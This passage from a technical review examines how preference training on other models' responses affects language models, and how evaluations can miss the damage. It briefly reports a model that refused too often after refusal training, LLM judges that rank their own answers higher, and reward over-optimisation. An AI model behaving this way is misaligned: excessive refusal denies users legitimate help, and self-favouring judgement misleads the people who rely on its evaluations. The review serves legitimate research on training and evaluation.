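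A few pairs then dominate training. If the logs of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance v, a weighted dataset is worth about exp(−v) times its size in unweighted data. Suppose the log ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pair of 200-token responses has 400 tokens, so v is 4, and 60,000 weighted pairs are worth about 1,100 unweighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, v is 16, and they are worth less than one.

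Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO avoid this product by weighting each token by its own ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 stays 0.95. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more stable than weighting whole responses. But a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the difference in how often each model would have reached that point, which is known in imitation learning as covariate shift.

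Reweighting cannot add a response that is missing from the data. In the orbit example, the only recorded pair has no sentence beginning "The Earth", so multiplying its loss by any number leaves the constant and adaptive policies tied at zero. Ackermann and colleagues point out that every language model gives every response some probability, which meets the formal condition for importance weighting. The weighted average is therefore correct with unlimited data, but UltraFeedback has only four responses per prompt.

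The weights also require the source model's probabilities. A developer reusing UltraFeedback would need them from all 17 source models, including GPT-4, whose parameters are not public.

### Taming the weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies DPO's loss by the importance weight and caps the weight to stop a few pairs from dominating. The best cap in the paper's tests was about 2.7. The weight's denominator is the reference model's probability, which is correct if the reference model wrote the pairs. But the trained and reference models are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of 1, whoever wrote it. The method can therefore correct for the model's drift during training but not for the use of other models' responses.

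Much of the benefit of weighting seems to come from effectively stopping training before performance declines. As training went on, the model became less likely to produce the recorded responses, so their weights shrank and the updates became smaller. With a weak pull towards the reference model, most competing methods did best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version levelled off. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the weighted version's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO.

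Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to the reward model instead. They periodically retrain it on the original labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. This requires no new labels, although PPO still samples new responses. To keep the weights stable, they raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one billionth into 0.98 and so leaves very little correction. In one summarisation test, their full method raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Changing the model from which PPO measures its KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, gave 67.5%.

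### Weighted preference optimization

An earlier method, weighted preference optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), does not need the source model's probabilities. It weights each pair in the dataset by the product of its two responses' probabilities under the current model. The weight is proportional to how often the pair would appear if one sampled pairs from the current model indefinitely and kept only those in the dataset.

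Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weighting gives the true on-policy average only if the source model was equally likely to write every response. However, WPO's weights are meant to approximate the current model's choices among the recorded pairs, whereas importance weights are meant to estimate its behaviour over all possible pairs.

Raw probabilities are no more usable than raw ratios. If a model gives each token of its own 200-token response a probability of 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−31. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean over tokens. The mean alone still favours prompts on which the model is confident, so an alignment step first divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point. Wang and colleagues later used the resulting weight, w(x, y), to measure consistency in InCo-DPO.

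If two words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.5 and the denominator is also 0.5, so either word contributes a factor of 1. A word that the model is certain to write also contributes a factor of 1. WPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by w(x, y⁺)·w(x, y⁻) and treats the weights as constants when calculating the gradient.

Wang and colleagues usually found weights of no more than about 0.6 for other models' responses. A pair in which both responses have that weight counts 36% as much as a typical on-policy pair. True importance weighting would reduce the pair's influence far more.

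Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback's pairs and on a hybrid dataset. For the hybrid data, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4-Turbo wrote one, and GPT-4-Turbo scored all six. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
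| DPO, UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, hybrid | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO, hybrid | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| WPO, hybrid with UltraFeedback filling gaps | 43.1 | 48.6 |

The alignment step contributed to the gain. Without it, Mistral reached only 22.0% on UltraFeedback's pairs.

Weighting UltraFeedback's pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama, more than the variation between runs. Switching DPO to the hybrid data raised it by 17.3 and 16.0 points, respectively. The larger gain can't be attributed to on-policy data alone, because GPT-4-Turbo supplied both responses and labels and was also the opponent in the benchmark.

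WPO also probably does not work by recovering a lost on-policy advantage. When Zhou and colleagues used WPO on each model's own responses, Llama did better than with UltraFeedback's pairs, but Mistral did slightly worse. So the weights helped Mistral even though there seemed to be no such advantage to recover. Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's, without weights, gave Mistral 25.0% on UltraFeedback.

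Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting them by the chosen response alone usually did worse than DPO. WPO may therefore help mainly by doing less to suppress responses that the model would hardly ever write. This fits Yan and colleagues' emphasis on rejected responses.

The improvement in chat came with a lower score on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Llama scored 66.7% after WPO on the hybrid data, compared with 75.1% after DPO on the same data.

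Later results were less favourable to WPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' six comparisons on summarisation and chat, WPO beat DPO three times and lost three times. The starting model had written the responses in those preference pairs, so WPO had less to correct than it does with UltraFeedback. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO reweights the pairs but keeps DPO's relative objective. WPO therefore does not rule out likelihood displacement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy training with WPO may still do worse than on-policy or hybrid training.

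### When the reference model prefers the wrong response

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, address a different mismatch. DPO trains a model relative to the reference model, but the finished model writes without it. Let Δ be the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference model. In this notation, DPO's loss is −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)). Yuan and colleagues replace Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative:

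L = −log σ( β[Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)] )

They call this Hybrid-DPO. Its abbreviation, HyPO, is the same as that of Song and colleagues' method, which is unrelated.

Suppose β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and training has raised Δ to −1. The trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but it has improved so much on the reference model that DPO's σ factor is only 0.12. Under Hybrid-DPO the factor is 0.73, so the pair still strongly influences training. Yuan and colleagues call DPO's early reduction of the weight on such pairs "premature satisfaction". With β at 0.01, as in their direct comparison with DPO, the two factors would be 0.495 and 0.502. The change then matters only when the responses' log probabilities differ by tens or hundreds, as they can in long responses.

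Stopping early can be correct under DPO's objective, which penalises distance from the reference model. If β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, the best policy has a Δ of −2, so it is still more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. Hybrid-DPO pushes Δ beyond that point, so it optimises a different objective. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may also amplify wrong labels whose effect the reference model would have limited.

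The change helped in practice. Llama-3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback with either DPO or Hybrid-DPO, using the same reference model and settings. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with Hybrid-DPO. DPO with an ordinary imitation loss added on the chosen responses reached 26.1%. Training took about seven hours with either DPO or Hybrid-DPO.

The paper's main results come from a stronger recipe, which reached 34.7% on this test. It adds a fixed margin to the loss and uses a reference model already trained on preferences with another method, SimPO. Less than half of the recipe's 10.4-point gain over DPO comes from the new treatment of Δ_ref, and the better reference model requires an extra training run. The full recipe beat eight offline methods, including SimPO at 30.7%. Yuan and colleagues showed that DPO's loss can be improved on fixed pairs, but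 they deliberately left out on-policy methods, so they did not measure how much of the on-policy advantage this recovers.

### Distilling a preference model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of the problem to the labels. A dataset normally records only which response won, not how strongly the judge preferred it. DPO can keep widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards even when the judge found them nearly equal.

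Their method, DP3O, first trains a separate preference model on the fixed pairs. For each pair, let p̂ be that model's probability that the chosen response is better, and let p be the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. The loss is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where q = α + (1 − α)p̂.

When α is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When α is 0, the preference model's probability, p̂, replaces the recorded label. If p̂ is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each pair therefore has a finite target that depends on how clear the preference is.

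Zhang and colleagues compared a separate preference model with the one implicit in a DPO policy. Both started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, relabelled by a larger reward model that the researchers treated as the truth. The separate model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the policy memorised them, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' view that judging responses is simpler to learn than writing them.

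They then trained Pythia-2.8B with each method. The win rates below average comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen ones.

| Method | Win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| d-DPO, which distils reward scores | 64.6 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 2.67 |

Two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored below ordinary DPO, at 54.7% and 58.3%, so the preference model's distinctions between clear and doubtful pairs seem to matter. DP3O also did worse with a preference model based on implicit rewards instead of its separate one.

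DP3O closed only half of the gap here, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. The setting may also have favoured DP3O, because the preference model had the same mathematical form as the rule that produced the labels. After training on UltraFeedback with DP3O, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and Llama-3-8B had 19.3%, compared with 18.2%. The gain for Llama is no larger than the benchmark's usual noise, and the DPO scores came from another paper.

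The fresh samples used in iterative DPO lost their advantage when the labels were poor. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O scored 59.6% and iterative DPO 54.4%. With 45% flipped, DP3O scored 39.9%, ordinary DPO 37.6% and iterative DPO 11.3%. A preference model trained on such labels often ranks the worse response higher, and each new round of iterative DPO trains the policy on those rankings.

### What repeated sampling costs

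Iterative DPO alternates between sampling and training. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a preference model first learns from the fixed pairs. The current policy then writes eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, the preference model picks the best and worst response to each, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The next round uses the updated policy and another third of the prompts. Online DPO repeats the cycle at every training step but, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, does not need the value network that PPO uses.

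With 60,000 prompts, this version of iterative DPO would need 480,000 responses and as many scores. Reusing every prompt in all three rounds would triple both numbers. A reward model can supply the scores cheaply, but human raters would be expensive, and Pan and colleagues note that frequent use of a judge raises labelling costs and requires more computation. Sampling a single batch before training, as they did for their mixed datasets, avoids this repeated judging.

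Stopping iterative DPO early can waste the work already put into it. It scored 41.2% after its first round and 61.8% after its second, still below offline DPO. It overtook offline DPO only in the third round, once it had used all the prompts.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the responses used for training need to be replaced. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses generated by a copy of the model, and varied only the number of updates before the copy received the latest weights. A checker marked answers to math problems, and a reward model scored responses to chat prompts. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

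| Copy updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | not tested |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Refreshing the responses occasionally worked nearly as well as sampling from the newest model at every step. Never refreshing them worked much worse, even though the starting model had written all the responses. These results therefore measure the harm from stale samples, not from other models' responses.

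Other training methods may tolerate less delay between sampling and training. *GAC* (2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell substantially when the samples were 16 updates old, and training collapsed when they were 32 updates old. A correction to the gradients restored Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for fresh samples. So a correction can nearly close the gap when the model itself wrote the samples fairly recently, but correcting for text from unrelated models is harder.

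Long responses make it harder to keep samples up to date with the model. When sampling and training run in parallel, a long response may be several updates out of date before it is complete. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this delay from the time between a response's completion and its use in training.

In their single-task experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues used a fifth of their processors for sampling (8 of 40) and the rest for training. But sampling typically accounts for over 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to *Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system.

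### How much of the gap the corrections close

Comparing each correction with DPO on the same fixed pairs and with DPO on data that include new samples gives a rough estimate of how much it recovers:

| Correction and model | DPO, fixed pairs | Corrected | DPO, new samples | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPO, Mistral-7B | 20.6 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 22% |
| WPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 35% |
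| Hybrid-DPO without extras, Llama-3-8B | 24.3 | 28.8 | not tested | unknown |
| DP3O, Pythia-2.8B | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 50% |

WPO probably recovers more of the on-policy advantage than its shares suggest, because the new data also included GPT-4-Turbo's responses and labels. The estimate for DP3O is less confounded, since DP3O and iterative DPO learned from the same original labels. But DP3O changes the labels rather than the weights, so its success suggests that part of the apparent advantage of fresh samples comes from the preference model used with them. The remaining half of the gap could come from responses missing from the fixed data or from iterative DPO's additional computation.

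The methods in each of these comparisons used different amounts of computation. DP3O took about 70% longer to train than DPO, and iterative DPO took about 70% longer than DP3O. WPO needs almost no more computation than DPO, while the hybrid data required generating six new responses per prompt and scoring them all with GPT-4-Turbo. A developer with little computation might therefore reasonably prefer a correction that closes only a third of the gap.

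The corrections are also hard to rank. Each of the three papers reports a baseline, either newly trained or quoted, for Mistral-7B trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, and these baselines scored 15.1%, 20.6% and 22.6% on AlpacaEval 2. This 7.5-point range is larger than the gains from WPO, DP3O or the basic version of Hybrid-DPO on that benchmark.

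## When do evaluations miss the damage?

A model can do well on the usual tests after preference training and still behave badly in use. For example, Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu on preference pairs from two weak models raised its average on 11 benchmarks but lowered its resistance to jailbreaks by about 15 points. Whether a test catches such a problem depends largely on who wrote the text it examines. Results on other models' text may reveal little about what the trained model writes itself.

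### Tests without the model's own writing

The easiest way to monitor preference training is to calculate the loss on held-out preference pairs. Another common measure is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of such pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. If other models wrote the dataset, both measures test the trained model only on other models' text. Both can therefore improve while the trained model's own responses get worse, as in Tang and colleagues' offline runs.

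Held-out pairs also tend to leave out the trained model's habitual mistakes. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about models that answer questions about images. Suppose a model usually answers "three" when a picture shows two dogs, and neither "three" nor "two" appears at that point in the preference pairs. The paper's analysis of a single training step implies that "three" will stay more likely than "two". This doesn't apply to words that the pairs contain, so a dataset that includes "two" can still correct the mistake. If the training pairs lack both words, held-out pairs from the same sources probably lack them too, so evaluating on those pairs would miss the error.

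Many multiple-choice benchmarks require no writing either. The evaluator gives the model a question with several possible answers and marks the response correct if the model assigns the highest probability to the right one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of small Chinese and English models. It used this method to test the base models, the versions before fine-tuning, on six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The base models had to write answers only for GSM8K's mathematics problems and HumanEval's programming tasks.

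Suppose a model gives the right answer's letter a probability of 2% and each of three wrong letters 1%. An evaluation that compares only these four probabilities counts the answer as correct, although the model would start its response with something else 95% of the time. Preference training could ruin those other responses without changing the score.

Chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 evaluate the trained model's own responses, but they rely on a judge that may be biased, and they usually use only one response per prompt.

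### Safety training with seven kinds of pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that sources of preference data can look equivalent on general benchmarks but have very different effects on safety. This group, which did not develop InCo-DPO, used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model to imitate 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then ran DPO on the same 10,000 prompts, varying the source of the responses.

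When the prompts came from UltraFeedback, the source of the chosen responses hardly affected average scores on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.58 both when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones, and when Llama wrote both and a reward model picked the best and worst.

In separate training runs, the prompts came from SafeRLHF, and the test consisted of 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses rated 5:

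| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's chosen | Model's own | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| SafeRLHF's chosen | SafeRLHF's rejected | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 0.26 | 0.28 |
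| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All six models were safest after training on their own responses. Training on their own responses also produced the safest models in a repeat of the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The general scores and the attack success rates come from different training runs, so the paper does not show that any one model passes the general tests but fails the safety test. The five general tests would probably have missed the problem even in the same run, because they usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers.

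### Signs of a shortcut

The training loss was misleading. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, as if the model had learned the task perfectly. When the model generated its own pairs, the loss fell slowly and stayed relatively high, yet the resulting model was much safer.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's own best and worst responses overlapped much more. They conclude that the models trained on GPT-4o's responses had learned superficial features of the writing instead of when to refuse. Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the chosen and rejected responses were moderately difficult for the classifier to separate. That makes sense,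 because a model can't learn from the comparison if nothing distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

The researchers then tried to find out which features the models were using. They started with pairs that combined SafeRLHF's chosen responses with a model's own rejected ones. Training on these pairs had given an attack success rate of 0.51. The rate was 0.49 after matching average lengths, 0.60 after removing stray formatting such as speaker labels and list symbols, and 0.53 after keeping only pairs that GPT-4 had rated equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so none of these changes is clearly more than noise.

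These controls leave the shortcut explanation plausible but unproven. Each removed only one feature, and the model could have relied on another. The researchers also didn't try them on the GPT-4o pairs, where the loss had fallen to nearly zero.

### Problems with the comparison

The three datasets with the worst results share a weakness besides their mixed sources. In all three, the researchers assumed that the outside response was better without scoring either response. But the models already had some safety training, so a model's own response to a harmful request might have been a good refusal. If GPT-4o also refused, training on the pair made the model's own refusals less likely for no good reason.

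A fairer comparison is between the two datasets where a reward model chose between responses of similar origin. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.26 with responses from the pool of six similar-sized models and 0.16 with its own. The standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so for one model it could be chance. But the rate was lower with the model's own responses in all six cases, by 0.14 on average, so they probably did have some advantage, though a much smaller one than the headline comparison between 0.56 and 0.16 suggests.

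Two other rows of the table make it unlikely that unfamiliar text was the main problem. With SafeRLHF's original pairs, which other models wrote, Llama's attack success rate was 0.27. When the researchers kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with Llama's own, the rate rose to 0.64. That change made the data more on-policy, so it should have lowered the rate if unfamiliar text was the main problem. It also meant that the source of each response perfectly predicted its label, as the shortcut explanation requires. Wrong labels could have contributed too, since nobody checked that Llama's responses were worse.

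The study relied on one judge, GPT-4o, which had also written some of the chosen responses. If GPT-4o favours writing like its own, this should have helped the models trained on its responses, so judge bias probably doesn't explain their poor results. A second measure, based on keywords typical of refusals, often gave different results from GPT-4o. For one Mistral model trained on responses from the pool of six, the attack success rate was 0.89 by keyword matching and 0.03 by GPT-4o's judgement. Keyword matching is crude and probably counts many harmless answers as successful attacks, but a gap this large is a good reason to read a sample of the responses.

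The paper's tables also omit the attack success rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

*Index SLM Technical Report* says that the Index model refused too often and forgot some of what it had learned when it was trained with human-written refusals as the chosen responses and its own responses as the rejected ones. Instructing the model to write the refusals itself avoided both problems, although the report gives no figures. An attack success rate alone would miss excessive refusal, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

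### When style outweighs quality

The formula for the policy with the lowest DPO loss shows how strong a shortcut can be. In an invented example, 95% of the chosen responses are in another model's style and 80% are good. Among the rejected responses, 5% are in that style and 50% are good. Style and quality are independent within each group, and the dataset pairs chosen and rejected responses at random.

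Under the formula from Pan and colleagues, a response's implicit reward is the log of its probability among the chosen responses divided by its probability among the rejected ones, plus a constant for the prompt. Switching from the model's own style to the other model's therefore raises the implicit reward by

log(0.95/0.05) − log(0.05/0.95) = log 361 ≈ 5.9

while improving a response from bad to good raises it by only

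log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = log 4 ≈ 1.4.

A bad response in the other model's style gets an implicit reward about 4.5 higher than a good response in the model's own style.

This policy still prefers good responses to bad ones within each style, so with unlimited training a model would learn both style and quality. In practice, training stops much sooner, and learning the style reduces the loss far more. Learning only the style would cut the average loss from 0.69 to 0.08, whereas learning only to recognise quality would cut it to 0.60.

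Once the model has learned the other model's style, it has little left to learn from the roughly 90% of pairs in which the chosen response is in that style and the rejected one is in its own. For these pairs, the σ factor in DPO's gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.003. The model then learns about quality mainly from the remaining 10%, in which both responses have the same style. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the trained model wrote every rejected one, there might be no such pairs. That would explain why the loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment fell to nearly zero so quickly.

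Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out pairs would select the wrong one here. A model that had learned only the style would rank 95% of the pairs correctly, compared with 65% for one that had learned only about quality.

This is shortcut learning, which need not involve compounding errors. A model that has learned a shortcut can go wrong from its first word, without drifting into unfamiliar text or making one mistake because of another. So the damage may be as large in short responses as in long ones.

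*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) provides more direct evidence that differences in style can do harm. It tested three models that learned updated facts from further pretraining and were then trained with DPO. On a test of those facts, all three were less accurate after ordinary DPO than without DPO. A modified method, which treats pairs that differ only in style separately from pairs that differ in their facts, gave better results than either. In another of the paper's datasets, the rejected response was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs, so length alone almost always identified the rejected response.

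A simple check of the whole dataset can miss this kind of shortcut. Curci and colleagues point out that stylistic differences between two source models can cancel out on average but still predict the label within each subject. For example, suppose the chosen responses use headings in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of coding answers, while the rejected responses use them in 20% and 80%. If the dataset contains equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, headings are equally common among chosen and rejected responses. But a model can learn to use headings to pick the chosen response with 80% accuracy, because the prompt reveals the subject.

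### Judges that favour a familiar style

A chat benchmark can miss a shortcut if its judge gives higher scores to the style the model has picked up. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B respond to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned separate copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model on each set of responses. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

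The bias score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of both judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives the same student 40%, the score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Since every large score involved Gemini, the bias may depend more on the particular models than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

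These students had learned by imitation. With DPO, the bias was only 5.2%, but in that experiment GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled the pairs and didn't write the responses. The result therefore doesn't show how much bias to expect when the judge, or a closely related model, wrote the chosen responses in a DPO dataset.

Style seems to cause much of the bias. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the students' responses to remove differences in style, and to 9.8% when formatting was removed. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a response is therefore a poor test for bias.

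Judges also tend to favour their own answers, although this is hard to measure because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing each judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares judges with one another. In its test, eight models ranked medical answers. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

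Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether by asking ten models to judge sets of story constraints that they or other models had selected from a shared list. The judges did not favour their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore hide the models' names as well as check for differences in style.

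This bias could affect comparisons between sources of preference data. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so it may overrate models trained on responses from GPT-4 or related models. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested WPO with a hybrid dataset that included GPT-4-Turbo's responses.

### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Reward models can misjudge text that differs from their training data. In one experiment cited in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. In another, the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO lost up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from a different model, while separate reward models lost less. Ackermann and colleagues point out that even unlimited data like the original training responses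 can produce a reward model that is wrong once the trained model's writing has changed.

A reward model's benchmark score is only of limited use for detecting this problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the RewardBench benchmark correlated with worse results after training.

Scores on a later version of the benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), predicted how well reward models would pick the best of 16 responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.87. *RewardBench 2* also tested 17 reward models by using them to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Reward models closely related to Tülu gave similarly good results, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But some of the top scorers started from a different Llama model, and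 these often failed to improve Tülu at all.

A plausible explanation is that picking from 16 ordinary responses gives a reward model few chances to make a serious mistake. But training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of text that neither model had produced or seen before.

Matrenok and colleagues sometimes used the same reward model to label the training pairs and to score the finished model, which makes such errors harder to find. If the reward model overrates confident answers, for example, training will make the model more confident and the final score will rise.

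Reward models do not always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that its developers adjusted using answers from four other models, then kept fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B. They had an answer key, so they could compare the reward with whether the response was correct for all 25,600 responses in each run. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed about the same throughout training. This is encouraging, but most chat prompts have no answer key, and the damage would also be harder to see there.

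### Failures that appear later in a conversation

A test with one response per prompt can also miss problems that develop over a conversation. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed AlpacaEval's prompts at the end of conversations with up to eight user turns. After DPO on single-turn pairs, Olmo 3 7B had a win rate of 42.8% on the prompts alone and 37.4% in the conversations. The win rate declined as the conversations got longer.

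Preference training narrowed this gap rather than causing it. Before DPO, the model scored 23.9% and 10.0%, a difference of 13.9 points, which DPO reduced to 5.4. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations to the preference data reduced it further, to 1.3 points, even though other models had written both responses in each new pair. The original data apparently lacked conversations, and other models' responses could make up for that.

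The test also cannot detect a model drifting because of its own mistakes, since GPT-4 wrote all the assistant's earlier replies. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had the trained model write those replies. They note that developers usually apply DPO only to the last reply in a recorded conversation. A low training error is then weak evidence that the model will do well in conversations shaped by its own replies, a problem known in imitation learning as covariate shift.

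REFUEL has the current model talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, then write two alternative replies and continue both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation, and training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies to match the difference in scores. Llama-3-8B trained this way did better than versions trained with DPO, especially in later turns, and outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations.

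The pattern fits covariate shift, but it could also have another cause. REFUEL credits a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which DPO on the last reply can't do, and that benefit would also show up in later turns.

To isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced those replies and left the user's messages unchanged. They tested five models on six kinds of task, including coding and database queries. When users revealed a request gradually instead of all at once, the models' average scores fell by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again recovered only 0.027 on average.

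The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the earlier replies had contained useful work. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. So a model's own replies can either cause or prevent later errors.

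Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the gradual version had gone worse. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. That share is probably somewhat inflated, because they tried several replacements in each conversation and repeated runs did not always agree. The distance between the replaced reply and the final answer made almost no difference, though one might expect early mistakes to matter most if errors compounded steadily.

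Neither REFUEL's evaluation nor these replacements compared preference data from different sources. They show that one-response tests can miss problems, but not that other models' preference pairs cause those problems.

### Checks for each kind of failure

Developers can look for most of these problems with a few additional tests, some of them before training begins:

- To look for a stylistic shortcut in the data, train a simple classifier to pick out the chosen responses from their length and formatting alone. Do this separately for each subject, so that opposite habits don't cancel out. If the classifier does well, have one model rewrite both responses in a common style, train a second copy of the model on the rewritten pairs, and compare the results.
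- To find out whether the trained model has learned the shortcut, collect good and bad responses in both its own style and the source model's. The shortcut dominates if bad responses in the source model's style get higher implicit rewards than good ones in the model's own.
- If a rule decides which response is better, such as always choosing GPT-4o's, have people or an independent judge compare a sample of pairs without knowing the sources. Many wins for the rejected responses mean that the labels are wrong.
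- For multiple-choice benchmarks, have the model write out its answers to the same questions before and after preference training. A drop in the written answers alone reveals damage that the usual scoring misses.
- For safety, measure the starting model as well as the trained one, and include harmless requests to detect excessive refusal. Distinguishing attack success rates of 0.26 and 0.16 with 80% reliability takes about 260 prompts per model, if the two sets of results are independent. People should also check some of the judge's ratings.
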